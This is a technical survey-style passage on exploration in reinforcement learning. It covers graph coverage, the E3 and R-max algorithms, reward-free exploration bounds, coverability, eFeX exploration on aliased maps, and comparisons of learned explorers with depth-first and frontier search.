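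The break-even rule gives a rough estimate of how much use would make up for the training in StreetLearn. Guntupalli and colleagues put the training of agents like the episodic planning network at billions of steps. Even one billion steps is five million episodes. If a training step takes as many resources as a step of real use, the hand-written explorer could have collected about 108 million goals with the same resources. The trained agent collects seven more goals per episode, so it would need about 15.5 million episodes of use to catch up. If simulation cut the resources per training step by a factor of a thousand, 15,500 episodes would be enough. If the difference in the rules accounts for most of the seven goals, both episode counts would be nearly three times as high.

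Whether training is worthwhile also depends on what the designer could have written instead. In the grid game, the trained network scores no higher than the tour, so training is never worthwhile if the tour is the alternative. But a designer who knew nothing about the layout might have only random exploration as an alternative, and the trained network beats that by almost nine rewards per episode.

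The number of goals collected also doesn't fully measure the downsides of exploration. Beck and colleagues argue that extensive training can be worthwhile where trying new behaviour is expensive or dangerous, because the agent can make its mistakes in a laboratory or a simulation. Trying every action from every position would be dangerous in a kitchen, where it would include turning on every burner, but on a street map it only wastes time.

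## How coverage of the transition graph limits reward

The hand-written explorer in StreetLearn took the shortest route to every goal, but only after it had tried every action from every view. An agent can often collect just as much reward after exploring a smaller part of the transition graph. The reward it can collect depends on which edges it has explored and, where actions have random results, on how often it has tried those actions.

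### Planning on explored edges

Suppose each action always has the same result and the agent plans only along edges it has explored. Its route to a goal can then be no shorter than the shortest explored path. If R steps remain and these shortest paths average m steps over the tasks that may come up, the expected number of completed tasks is at most about R/m.

Suppose the newcomer to the city becomes a courier, who gets a new address after each delivery. With an hour left and explored routes that average 6 minutes, the courier can make 10 deliveries. With a full map, the average might fall to 4 minutes, which would allow 15. If x more minutes of exploring would lower the average from m to m′, exploring pays when

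(R − x)/m′ > R/m, which means x < R(1 − m′/m).

The courier should therefore complete the map only if doing so takes less than 20 minutes. With half an hour left, the limit falls to 10 minutes.

The courier can leave streets unexplored without losing reward if the explored part contains a shortest path for every possible trip. A city of 100 junctions with three exits each has 300 directed edges. If every trip ends at the office, the courier needs to know only one exit from each of the other 99 junctions, one that starts a shortest path to the office. Knowing those 99 edges allows the same reward as knowing all 300. If trips can start and end anywhere, the courier needs almost every edge, because the street between two neighbouring junctions is the only one-step route between them.

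The courier can have the best routes without knowing that they are the best. Suppose the shortest explored route to a goal takes L steps. Any shorter route must leave the explored part of the graph at some junction. If that junction is k explored steps from the start, the route takes at least k + 1 steps, so only untried exits fewer than L − 1 steps from the start can lead to a shorter route. For the newcomer's three-street walk to the office, these are the exits at home and at the junctions one street away, and the newcomer can confirm that the walk is the shortest without exploring anything farther off.

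### When actions have random results

In other environments, the same action can lead to different places from the same state. A robot's wheels may slip, or a bus may take a diversion. Trying an action once reveals only one of its possible results, so coverage depends on how often the agent has tried it. The *known part* of the environment is the set of state-action pairs (an action and the state where the agent takes it) that the agent has tried often enough to estimate where they lead.

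Let H be the number of steps in an episode, and suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1. To see how much the agent can miss outside the known part, compare the real environment with a copy in which it earns nothing after leaving that part. Until it leaves, the two environments are identical, and any policy earns the same in both. If V is the policy's true value (its expected reward per episode), V<sub>K</sub> its value in the copy, and p its probability of leaving the known part during an episode, then

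V − V<sub>K</sub> = p × (average reward after leaving) ≤ pH,

because at most H steps remain after it leaves, and none earns more than 1.

Suppose that in a 20-step episode, a policy earns 12 points on the known part of the graph and has a 5% chance of leaving it. Its true value is between 12 and 13. If it could leave only in the last five steps, the upper limit would fall to 12.25. Unknown parts of the graph therefore matter little if they are hard to reach or can be reached only late in the episode.

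### Exploit well or reach something unknown

An agent can use the same inequality to decide when it can stop exploring. Let p* be the probability that the optimal policy leaves the known part of the graph. The optimal policy's true value is at most Hp* more than it earns on the known part. By planning on the known part, the agent can find a policy that earns at least as much there, so this policy falls short of the optimum by at most Hp*.

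An agent that will accept a shortfall of ε can stop exploring if no policy has more than an ε/H chance of leaving the known part of the graph. Otherwise, it can use its map to compute a policy with a greater than ε/H chance of leaving the known part. With H = 20 and ε = 0.2, the threshold is 1%.

E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, computes one policy for collecting reward in the known part of the environment and another for leaving that part. It follows the second policy only if the chance of leaving is high enough.

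R-max, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, needs only one policy. It plans as if the agent would earn the maximum reward on every step after leaving the known part of the graph. A policy's estimated value under this assumption is never lower than its true value, so the highest estimate is at least the true value of the best policy. If the policy with that estimate has probability p of leaving the known part, its true value is at most Hp below the estimate. The policy therefore either comes within ε of the optimum or has more than an ε/H chance of leaving the known part. The agent can follow it without working out which is true.

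Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* why a variant of R-max can spend only a limited number of episodes exploring. If there are S states and A actions, and a state-action pair becomes known after m tries, the agent can try unknown pairs at most mSA times. Each exploring episode has more than an ε/H chance of including such a try, so the agent can have at most about mSAH/ε exploring episodes on average.

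In the city of 100 junctions with three exits each, one try per exit is enough, and a plan is certain either to leave the known part or to stay in it, so the agent needs at most 300 exploring episodes. If the exits had random results and each needed 50 tries, the limit would be 15,000 tries. With a 1% chance of leaving the known part in each episode, that would take 1.5 million episodes. These are worst-case figures, since most unknown places are easier to reach. The estimates for the known part also contain errors, which shrink only with the square root of m, the number of tries per exit, so halving them takes four times as many tries.

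### Exploring before anyone has set a reward

E3 and R-max explore to maximize one reward function, so they can ignore places that could not increase their reward. An agent that gets its goals only after exploring cannot tell which places those are. Jin and colleagues studied the extreme case, in an environment that does not change. In the *exploration phase*, the agent runs episodes without seeing any reward. In the *planning phase*, it receives a reward function and must find a policy within ε of the optimum from the data it has collected. The guarantee must hold for any number of reward functions, even ones chosen to exploit weak points in the data.

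Their agent seeks out each state in turn:

1. For each state s and each step h of the episode, it sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h, and 0 for everything else. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to reach s at that step.
2. It runs an existing learning algorithm on this reward for a fixed number of episodes and keeps all the policies that the algorithm used. It changes each of them to pick a random action on reaching s, so that the data will include every action there.
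3. It pools the policies for all states and steps. It then runs a further set of episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the pool.
4. It counts where each action led in these episodes and uses the proportions as its estimated transition probabilities.

When a reward function arrives, any standard planning method can use the estimated map.

For states that are not too hard to reach, the data contain each state-action pair at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could visit it. The factor of 2 arises because the policies used to reach a state do so, on average, at least half as often as the best policy would. The factor of A comes from choosing an action at random on arrival, and the factor of SH from dividing the data equally among all combinations of state and step. With 100 states, three actions and 20 steps, a pair that some policy could visit in every episode would appear,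 on average, at least once in every 12,000 episodes. This minimum rate is low, and it is proportionally lower for pairs that policies can visit less often.

No amount of exploring gives good data on a state that the agent almost never reaches. Jin and colleagues therefore ignore every state that no policy reaches with a probability of at least

δ = ε/(2SH²).

At any one step, the chance of being in one of these states is less than Sδ. Being there can distort the value of a policy by at most H, and there are H steps, so the total error is less than H × H × Sδ = ε/2. In the example, with ε = 0.2, the agent can ignore any state that it would reach less than once in 400,000 episodes.

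The R-max variant requires the same number of tries for every state-action pair, however rarely the agent can reach it, and its guarantee is much weaker. The agent earns 1 for each unknown state and 0 for each known one, so it always heads for unknown states. Jin and colleagues show that the variant needs at most H<sup>11</sup>S²A/ε³ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with H<sup>5</sup>S²A/ε² for their own method at small ε. Both figures are upper limits, so some of the difference may come from a looser analysis.

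Jin and colleagues also proved that every method needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. Their upper limit was higher by a factor of H³, or 8,000 for an episode of 20 steps. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, closed this gap for environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. They raised the lower limit to H³S²A/ε², which an earlier algorithm already achieves. In their worst case, the agent can wait at the start, and the reward may require it to leave at one particular step, so it has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each possible departure time.

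### Why preparing for any reward takes S times as long

An agent that knows its reward in advance needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, according to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* by Steier (2025). Preparing for any reward takes S times as many, because the agent has to estimate the probability of every possible result of each action, not just an average.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 places with equal probability, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. If 50 places chosen in advance give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, the true average reward is 0.5, and the agent's estimate will typically be off by about 0.005. Some of the 50 places will come up more often than expected and others less often, but these errors mostly cancel.

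Suppose someone puts the reward, after seeing the data, only on the places that came up more than 100 times. The errors are then all in the same direction, and the agent overestimates the action's value by about 0.04, which could lead it to choose that action over a better one. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take about 60 times as many tries, and this multiple grows in proportion to the number of places.

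Jin and colleagues built their lower bound from a worst case in which each action at a certain state leads to many other states with almost equal probabilities, and the agent has to learn the small differences. They put about S copies of this state at the bottom of a branching tree and let the reward determine which one the agent must visit, so the agent has to learn the differences at every copy.

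Learning S rewards separately, each from scratch, would take an agent as many episodes as building one map that serves every reward. The map is therefore worth building only if the agent will face more than about S different rewards, or if it will have no chance to explore once it receives them. Steier describes this kind of exploration as an upfront investment in coverage that later tasks share.

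Real agents rarely face an opponent who designs rewards to exploit their errors. In a navigation task with S possible goals, the designer can list all the rewards beforehand, even without knowing which one the agent will face. Ridel and Cohen's method needs fewer episodes when the rewards come from such a list, but only if the task requires high accuracy. The table omits constants and logarithms, so its figures are useful only for comparison.

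| What the agent knows while exploring | Growth in episodes needed | With S = 100, A = 3, H = 20, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its one reward | SAH³/ε² | 60 million |
| A list of possible rewards | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | 24 billion |
| Nothing about the reward | S²AH³/ε² | 6 billion |

At this accuracy, the guarantee for a list is worse than the guarantee for any reward, so the agent would do better to ignore the list. The list begins to help when ε falls below 1/H, or 0.05, and saves nearly the full factor of 100 only when ε is well below 1/(SH), or 0.0005. Ridel and Cohen point out that a gap remains between the upper and lower limits at low accuracy, so a better method may exist.

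### Dividing up the visits

Ridel and Cohen's agent also replaces the separate search for each state with a single run. In every episode, each state-action pair carries an artificial reward of 1/(c + n), where n is the number of earlier visits and c is a constant. The reward shrinks with each visit, which pushes the agent towards pairs it has visited less often. In effect, this nearly maximises the sum of the logarithms of the visit frequencies. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the agent cannot compensate for ignoring one pair by visiting others more.

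*From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) places this objective in a larger family. Each pair has a weight μ for its importance or difficulty and a frequency d with which the agent visits it. Its priority for further visits is (μ/d)<sup>ρ</sup>, where the designer chooses ρ. If the agent visits one pair as often as its weight requires and a second pair half as often as its weight requires, the second pair has twice the priority of the first at ρ = 1 (the logarithmic case), four times at ρ = 2, and about 1,000 times at ρ = 10. As ρ increases, the agent concentrates on whichever pair it has covered worst relative to its weight.

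The weights can also reflect how random an action's results are. With one choice of weights, ρ = 2 minimises the average error in the estimated transition probabilities, and the agent more often visits actions with unpredictable results. Gu and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities when it plans these visits. Their algorithm therefore gives the ideal division of visits, which an agent without a map could only approximate.

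### Coverability

Performance guarantees that weaken as the number of states grows are of little use to a robot with a camera, because almost every image is a new state. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) replaces the number of states with a measure of how much policies can differ in the states they reach.

Let d<sub>h</sub><sup>π</sup>(x, a) be the probability that policy π is in state x and takes action a at step h. Let μ<sub>h</sub>(x, a) be the share of this pair in some data set. The ratio d/μ is large if the policy often uses a pair that is rare in the data. *Coverability* is the smallest value to which the best possible data set could limit this ratio:

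C = min<sub>μ</sub> max<sub>π, h, x, a</sub> d<sub>h</sub><sup>π</sup>(x, a)/μ<sub>h</sub>(x, a).

Xie and colleagues show that C has a simpler form. At each step, every pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. C is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest. If no ratio exceeds C, each pair's share of the data must be at least its highest probability divided by C. The shares add up to 1, so C cannot be smaller than the sum. A data set whose shares are proportional to the highest probabilities achieves exactly that value.

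Suppose a house has ten rooms, each of which can look 1,000 different ways depending on the light, and a robot has three actions. The robot could face 30,000 combinations of image and action. Even a policy that always reaches a given room sees any particular image there only once in 1,000 visits on average, so the sum over all combinations is 30,000 × 1/1,000 = 30, the number of rooms times the number of actions. More images per room would not change the sum. Xie and colleagues prove that the same is true of other things the robot can see but not influence, such as traffic outside a window.

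They then prove that an agent can explore efficiently whenever C is small, even if it doesn't know what the ideal data set would look like. The agent uses GOLF, an existing algorithm that keeps every candidate value function (an estimate of future reward from each state and action) that fits its experience and follows the most optimistic one. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, the reward lost over T episodes grows no faster than H√(CT), apart from logarithmic factors. In the house, the agent would need about 1,000 times fewer episodes to reach a given average loss than a guarantee based on all 30,000 combinations implies.

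The proof limits how often the agent's predictions can be badly wrong. While a state-action pair is still new, the agent may misjudge its value by a lot, but these early errors total at most about 2C for each step of the episode. After that, the agent has seen the pair often enough for past data to narrow the set of plausible value functions. When C is small, different policies reach so many of the same pairs that most experience is useful for many policies.

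The guarantee requires that looking one step ahead from any candidate value function gives another candidate. This condition is demanding, and adding candidates does not necessarily help, because the set must also contain the result of looking one step ahead from each new one. Xie and colleagues did not know whether an agent could do without this condition.

An agent that only plans from existing data needs less coverage. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the data need to cover only the states and actions that the best policy uses. In the city, this means one shortest path per trip. But Xie and colleagues prove that the existence of such data does not make exploration efficient. Running the best policy would produce such data in any environment, so the fact that they could exist doesn't indicate how hard that policy is to find.

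*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the link between coverability and exploration to agents that see only an episode's outcome rather than the reward for each step. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that low coverability is not enough for an agent that has a set of candidate policies but no candidate value functions. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that coverability depends on the set of policies as well as on the environment. Ruling out some policies in advance can therefore reduce C by lowering the highest probability of reaching a pair.

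### Coverage in language models

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to language models, where the policy writes an answer piece by piece. Coverage then means the probability that the model gives to good answers before reinforcement learning begins. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the best. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a good answer, 1,000 attempts will include at least one about 63% of the time, while ten attempts will do so about 1% of the time.

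Training with a reward for complete success has the same limit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that first learned the correct derivation for a mathematical task reached about 85% exact answers through reinforcement learning. The unmodified model stalled near 10% because it hardly ever produced a complete derivation and so received almost no reward to learn from. Unlike R-max, this training does not steer the model towards what it has not tried.

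*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) describes one way to ease this limit. Under additional assumptions, a model that explores over several turns needs good coverage only of each next piece of text, not of whole answers. The difference can be very large, because a model is much less likely to make a long series of correct choices by chance than a single one.

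### Agents that infer edges they have never crossed

The limit on reward from planning only over explored edges doesn't apply to an agent that can work out where an untried action leads. Guntupalli and colleagues' agent worked this out in the grid game from what it had learned of the grid's structure.

Fang and Rajan found that a trained network can make similar inferences without a hand-written planner. They showed their transformer a roundabout walk from a start cell to a reward on a 5 by 5 grid, and then let it choose its own moves from the start. It took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, even though that route passed through cells that were not on the walk. Random moves would have followed the shortest route 2% of the time, and a planner restricted to explored edges would never have taken it.

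Two features of the task made it easier for the transformer. The grid had the same layout in every training and test environment, so the transformer could learn the geometry in advance and only had to infer where the start and the reward were. Neighbouring cells also had similar observations, which provided information about cells it had never visited. Fang and Rajan used only two combinations of start, reward and walk, each with 100 sets of observations, so the success rate might be quite different for other shortcuts.

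Fang and Rajan's branching mazes provide evidence of a simpler inference that does not depend on a fixed layout. The transformer was trained on mazes of varying shapes and tested on one it had not seen. It had learned to infer how to reverse a move, so walking along a corridor in one direction also taught it the way back, giving it two edges of the transition graph for each one it crossed. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, using the same recorded walks. When the starting place had appeared only after the last reward in the record, Q-learning did worse because it had seen only moves leading away from the reward.

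The inequality V − V<sub>K</sub> ≤ pH still holds for these agents if the known part includes the edges they have correctly inferred. The lower bounds of Jin and colleagues and of Ridel and Cohen are less relevant to them, because those proofs allow environments where an agent cannot infer one transition probability from another. A grid or a street network has many patterns that make such inferences possible.

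An inferred edge can be wrong. Suppose the agent knows a route of eight steps and infers a shortcut of four, and each of the four edges has an independent 90% chance of being right. The shortcut then works about 66% of the time. Trying it reduces the expected length of the trip if a failed attempt takes at most 15 steps in all, including the way back to a known route. The agent also learns something from a failure, so shortcuts that are less likely to work can be worth trying when it has many trips left.

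## Choosing moves by expected information when places look alike

An agent can try every action once, as the hand-written explorer did in StreetLearn, only if it can tell where it is and what it has already tried there. That is difficult when different places look the same. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (Lazaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with an algorithm called eFeX, short for "efficient exploration". Before each move, the agent uses its current map to work out which actions are likely to give it the most information about the rest of the environment. eFeX follows no fixed script and needs no meta-training.

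### How identical rooms produce a wrong map

Suppose a building has two identical grey rooms at opposite ends, each with one door. The first room opens into the kitchen and the second into the library, which is 11 steps from the kitchen. The two rooms are an example of *perceptual aliasing*, where different places produce the same observation.

An agent that treats the grey rooms as one place finds that the same door sometimes leads to the kitchen and sometimes to the library. After ten exits from each room, its map gives both results a probability of one half. The map therefore contains a shortcut that doesn't exist. From the kitchen, the agent expects to step into the grey room and come out in the library half the time, which would make the trip four steps long on average, but it comes back to the kitchen every time. Each failure makes the shortcut look a little worse, but the agent has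 to fail 35 times before the real route looks equally good.

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) introduced the clone-structured graph, which avoids this mistake because it can give each grey room its own clone. The agent in that paper explored at random. Lazaro-Gredilla and colleagues kept the graph but replaced the random moves.

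### Scoring an action

For every node and action, the agent counts how often the action has led to each possible destination. It adds a small constant α to the count c<sub>i</sub> for destination i to get b<sub>i</sub> = c<sub>i</sub> + α. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent a belief about unknown probabilities. The agent estimates the probability of destination i as b<sub>i</sub>/B, where B is the sum of all the b<sub>i</sub>, and becomes more confident as B grows. Lazaro-Gredilla and colleagues set α to 0.0002. With such a small value, the agent starts out expecting a given action at a given node to lead almost always to the same place, without knowing which place that is.

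The score of an action is the information that the agent expects to gain by trying it once more:

u = H(b/B) + Σ<sub>i</sub> (b<sub>i</sub>/B) ψ(b<sub>i</sub> + 1) − ψ(B + 1).

H is entropy, H(p) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>, which measures how unpredictable a result is. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The first term measures how unpredictable the result is to the agent now. Some of that unpredictability would remain even if the agent knew the true probabilities, and exploring cannot remove it, so the other two terms subtract it.

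The table applies the formula to an action with four possible destinations. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

| Results so far | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| Never tried | 1.39 |
| One try | 0.005 |
| Ten tries, all leading to the same place | 0.0005 |
| Two tries, leading to different places | 0.19 |
| Ten tries, split evenly between two places | 0.05 |
| 100 tries, split evenly between two places | 0.005 |

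An untried action scores almost 300 times as much as one the agent has tried once. If the second try leads to a different place than the first, the score rises about fortyfold, because the agent has learned that the action is less predictable than it seemed. The score then falls as the agent learns how likely each outcome is. By contrast, an agent that earned a bonus whenever its prediction was wrong would have a reason to keep trying an action with random outcomes forever.

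The table also shows how a wrong map can misdirect exploration. If the agent merged the two grey rooms, their door would look like an action with random results. After ten tries, that door would score about 100 times as much as an ordinary door, although the agent could learn from it only that its map was wrong.

### From scores to moves

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action at its current node can stay among familiar rooms while an untried door waits a few steps away. eFeX avoids this by using value iteration, which spreads the scores across the map. It gives each node z a value V(z) and repeatedly applies

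V(z) ← max<sub>a</sub> [(1 − γ)u(z, a) + γ Σ<sub>z′</sub> P(z′ | z, a)V(z′)],

where P is the agent's estimate of where action a leads. A familiar room thus gets a high value if it lies on the way to something unknown. With the discount factor γ at 0.9999, information 100 steps away still counts for 99% of its full score.

The complete algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The agent calculates the score of every action at every node from its counts.
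2. It runs value iteration on its current map.
3. It takes the action with the highest value at the node where it believes it is.
4. It adds the new observation to its history and refits the clone-structured graph to all of it.
5. It works out its most likely route through the new graph and recounts where each action led.

The designer must choose in advance how many nodes each observation can have. Lazaro-Gredilla and colleagues allowed about twice as many as the environment needed, because the fitting procedure often produced poor maps with only the number needed.

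Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, had already combined a similar information score with value iteration for agents that can see which state they are in. Their results suggest that the need for planning depends on the environment. In mazes of 36 rooms, with 30 hidden transporters that all led to the same place, choosing the most informative action at each step did no better than moving at random. Value iteration did much better, though it looked only ten steps ahead. In another type of environment, where any action could lead to any of ten states, random moves did about as well as an idealised explorer that could jump to any state it chose.

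### Why random walks can take exponentially long

Planning is especially valuable where one wrong move undoes many right ones. Suppose the end of a chain is 20 moves from the start. At each node, one action leads forward and the other leads back to the start. Let E<sub>k</sub> be the average number of steps a random walk needs to get k nodes forward. It must first get k − 1 nodes forward and then take one more step, which has a one in two chance of sending it back to begin again. Therefore

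E<sub>k</sub> = E<sub>k−1</sub> + 1 + E<sub>k</sub>/2, which gives E<sub>k</sub> = 2<sup>k+1</sup> − 2.

For 20 moves, the average is about 2.1 million steps, and each additional node doubles it. An agent that remembers which actions failed needs at most 230 steps. It makes at most one mistake at each node. These mistakes, including the walks back up the chain, take at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, and the final walk to the end takes another 20.

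The random walk is so slow because the edges are one-way. Cooper and Frieze (2011), in *Stationary distribution and cover time of random walks on random digraphs*, contrast such a chain with graphs whose edges work in both directions. On those graphs, a random walk visits all n nodes in at most about 4n³/27 steps on average, or roughly 1,400 for 21 nodes. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) cites a theorem that when wrong actions lead back to the start of a chain, the number of observations needed by Q-learning with occasional random moves also grows exponentially with the chain's length.

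Remembering failed actions helps only if the agent can find out where they failed. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes an environment that works like a combination lock. Every step looks the same until the last, when the agent learns whether all its choices were right. If it must choose among four actions ten times, any method needs on the order of a million attempts in the worst case. eFeX has the same limitation. It can distinguish places that look identical only if a later observation depends on which one the agent was in, and only if the agent reaches that observation often enough to detect the difference.

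### Results when every place looks different

Lazaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared eFeX with MAX, an algorithm from *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018), in environments without aliasing. MAX uses the same information score but estimates it by training several neural networks on different parts of the agent's experience and measuring how much their predictions disagree.

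Both algorithms explored a chain of 50 nodes. At each node, one action leads left and the other right, but which is which varies at random from node to node, so the agent can't cross the chain by repeating one action. Each episode lasts 59 steps and starts at the second node, 48 steps from the far end. A random walk reaches the far end in about one episode in 50 billion.

eFeX typically tried all 100 actions within 11 episodes, or about 650 steps. MAX needed 18 episodes, including three of random moves at the start. In the tests by Shyam and colleagues, two deep Q-learning agents had covered only 40% after 60 episodes. Shyam and colleagues call such agents reactive, because they have to come across something new by chance before they can learn to return to it. By then, it may no longer be new. MAX and eFeX can plan a route to an action whose result they have never seen.

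In a harder version of the chain, both actions at the left end are random, and each has an even chance of moving the agent one node to the right or leaving it in place. This can trap agents that mistake randomness for something they can learn. The change slowed MAX considerably but hardly affected eFeX, as expected from the scores in the table.

eFeX calculates the score exactly and also plans differently from MAX, so these results do not show how much each change contributed. The chain also suits an algorithm that keeps a separate count for every place. MAX can be used where such counts are impossible, because no two states are ever exactly alike. In one of its tests, a simulated four-legged robot reached the far end of a U-shaped maze in 12,000 steps, when reactive explorers were only about halfway.

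### Results with aliasing and randomness

Lazaro-Gredilla and colleagues knew of no suitable method to compare with eFeX in environments where places look alike, so they compared it only with random moves. Their first test used mazes in which an average of ten cells shared each observation. Most moves into a wall left the agent where it was, but one in ten sent it back to a fixed home cell, much like the wrong actions in the chain above. eFeX fully explored a 59-cell maze in 5,000 steps, while the random walk had not finished after 20,000. The random walk's disadvantage grew exponentially with the size of the maze.

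They then tried five other layouts and made the agent's movements unreliable. Each move had a 10% chance of carrying the agent at least one cell too far, and the agent could not directly observe when this happened. The cell it reached often looked the same as the one it had aimed for, so the unreliable movements and the look-alike cells made each other harder to deal with.

| Layout | Main difficulty | eFeX compared with random moves |
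|---|---|---|
| 21 × 21 grid, and 7 × 7 × 7 grid in three dimensions | Reaching the last few cells | Somewhat better |
| Four 10 × 10 grids joined by corridors | Finding the way out of each grid | Better on every measure |
| Two mazes, one with wide corridors and one sparse | Making long series of correct moves | Better on every measure |

Lazaro-Gredilla and colleagues measured how much of the environment the agent had visited separately from how well its map distinguished places. An agent can visit every cell and still confuse two of them. With both aliasing and slipping, the map became almost perfect after 30,000 to 50,000 steps, depending on the layout. The 21 × 21 grid has 1,764 combinations of cell and action, so the agent took an average of 17 to 28 steps for each. They also ran the layouts with less aliasing and less slipping, and found that aliasing and slipping each slow the agent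 down but don't make it fail altogether.

Random moves are a weak baseline in mazes where wrong turns carry such heavy penalties. The comparison shows that choosing moves by expected information works on an aliased map, but a simpler rule, such as heading for the nearest untried action on the same clone-structured graph, might have done as well.

### Costs and limits

eFeX avoids the training that a learned explorer needs, but it does much more computing during the run. As written, the algorithm refits the map to the agent's whole history after every move. A run of 5,000 steps therefore processes about 12.5 million past steps, even if each refit needs only one pass through the history, and doubling the length of the run quadruples that number. Lazaro-Gredilla and colleagues suggest replanning only every few steps, which saves some of the work.

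The planning step is also approximate because value iteration treats the scores as fixed. A plan can count an untried door's full score each time it passes through, even though the first try removes more than 99% of that score. Replanning after each move corrects the scores but cannot guarantee the best order for visiting several unknown places. Little and Sommer faced the same problem and pointed out that only the actions the agent takes lose value, so most scores stay accurate from one move to the next.

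eFeX has a more specific weakness when places are aliased. After each refit, it takes the single most likely route through the map and counts the transitions as if the agent had certainly made them, so a move does not score higher for revealing which of two identical-looking rooms the agent is in. Guntupalli and colleagues had suggested choosing moves for that purpose. eFeX also assumes that a place looks the same on every visit, which is rarely true of camera images. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) extends the clone-structured graph to images of handwritten digits that differ from visit to visit, so the agent must also learn which images count as the same observation.

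eFeX ignores reward entirely. An untried door in a dead end scores as much as one on the way to every goal, and the score has no term for the number of steps left. The resulting map can still be useful for many goals. Little and Sommer interrupted their agents at several points and tested how well each could use its map to reach a target or collect randomly placed rewards. The agent that planned for information was among the best in all their environments. In these tests, it also did better than an agent that had explored by travelling to one self-chosen target after another.

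If the finished map saves ten steps on each trip, an agent that explores for 40,000 steps without earning any reward needs 4,000 trips to break even. This could be reasonable for a robot that will work in the same building for years.

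## Learned explorers against depth-first and frontier search

In environments where places look alike, eFeX was compared only with random moves, which are easy to beat. Depth-first search and frontier search are much stronger baselines, although either can be written in a few lines and neither needs training. Several groups have compared them with learned explorers, usually using coverage as the score.

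### Two rules that need no training

An agent using *depth-first search* moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever its current node has one. Otherwise, it steps back along the edge by which it first reached that node and looks for unvisited neighbours there. If every edge works in both directions and the agent can see which nodes are next to it, it crosses only the n − 1 edges that lead it to new nodes, each at most once in each direction, so it visits all n nodes within 2(n − 1) steps. No explorer can visit them in fewer than n − 1 steps, so depth-first search takes at most twice as many steps as the best possible route. In a city of 100 junctions, the limit is 198 steps. If the agent can't see where edges lead, it has to try them all, and the limit rises to twice the number of edges.

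The *frontier* is the set of places the agent knows about but has not visited. *Nearest-frontier search*, called the nearest-neighbour algorithm in graph theory, always takes the shortest known route to the closest of these places, so it can use a shortcut where depth-first search would retrace its steps. Chiotellis and Cremers (2021), in *Neural Online Graph Exploration*, cite a proof that its route is longer than the best possible one by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with n. If every edge takes one step, this guarantee is weaker than the factor of two for depth-first search, but it also holds when some edges are much longer than others. In practice, nearest-frontier search usually needs fewer steps than depth-first search.

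A robot's map is often a grid of cells marked free, occupied or unknown, and its frontier consists of the free cells next to unknown ones. *Biasing Frontier-Based Exploration with Saliency Areas* (2025) describes a common refinement, in which the robot weighs the distance to each part of the frontier against an estimate of how much it would see from there.

One-way edges remove the guarantee for depth-first search because the agent cannot step back along them. If every junction can be reached from every other, explored streets always lead from the agent's position to some untried exit, but the route may pass through almost every junction. With 100 junctions and 300 one-way streets, the agent may need up to 100 steps for each street, or 30,000 in all. If the same 300 exits belonged to 150 two-way streets, it would need at most 300 steps. In some one-way graphs, a single move can also take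 the agent into a part it can never leave.

### A policy trained to visit new places

In *Learning Transferable Graph Exploration*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to visit as many different nodes as possible in a fixed number of steps. The agent's reward for each step was the share of the environment that the step newly covered, so its total reward for an episode was its final coverage. It trained on randomly generated mazes, and its weights stayed fixed when it was tested on new ones.

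Each maze had 36 cells, and the agent had 36 steps. It received a graph of the part it had explored and the cells next to its current one. On average, random moves covered 33% of the maze (about 12 cells), depth-first search with a random choice of neighbour covered 54% (about 19), and the trained policy covered 72% (about 26). The depth-first agent reached a new cell on roughly every second step, as one would expect in a maze with many dead ends.

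One set of versions of the network received only the current situation, and the other also received a running summary of all earlier steps.

| What the network received | Coverage without history | Coverage with history |
|---|---|---|
| Current cell only | 34% | 66% |
| All visited cells, without their connections | 42% | 67% |
| Full graph of the explored part | 66% | 72% |

Without a history or a graph, the trained agent did no better than moving at random, because it could not tell which cells it had already visited. Adding either one brought coverage to 66%, and adding the second gained only another six points. The graph therefore helps much less when the agent already has a history. Dai and colleagues suggest that it still helps because the recurrent network that summarises the history forgets some of it.

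The same method can also generate inputs for software testing, where coverage is the share of a program's branches that the inputs trigger. On programs in Karel, a small teaching language, the trained network covered 75% of the branches with one input and 95% with five. AFL and Neuzz, two tools that generate large numbers of partly random inputs, reached 76% and 74% with five. The network had trained on more than 200,000 Karel programs, whereas AFL started afresh on each one. An exact solver covered 84% with one input on the programs it could solve, but it failed on 55 of the 467 test programs and took about four hours, while the network needed only seconds for the whole set.

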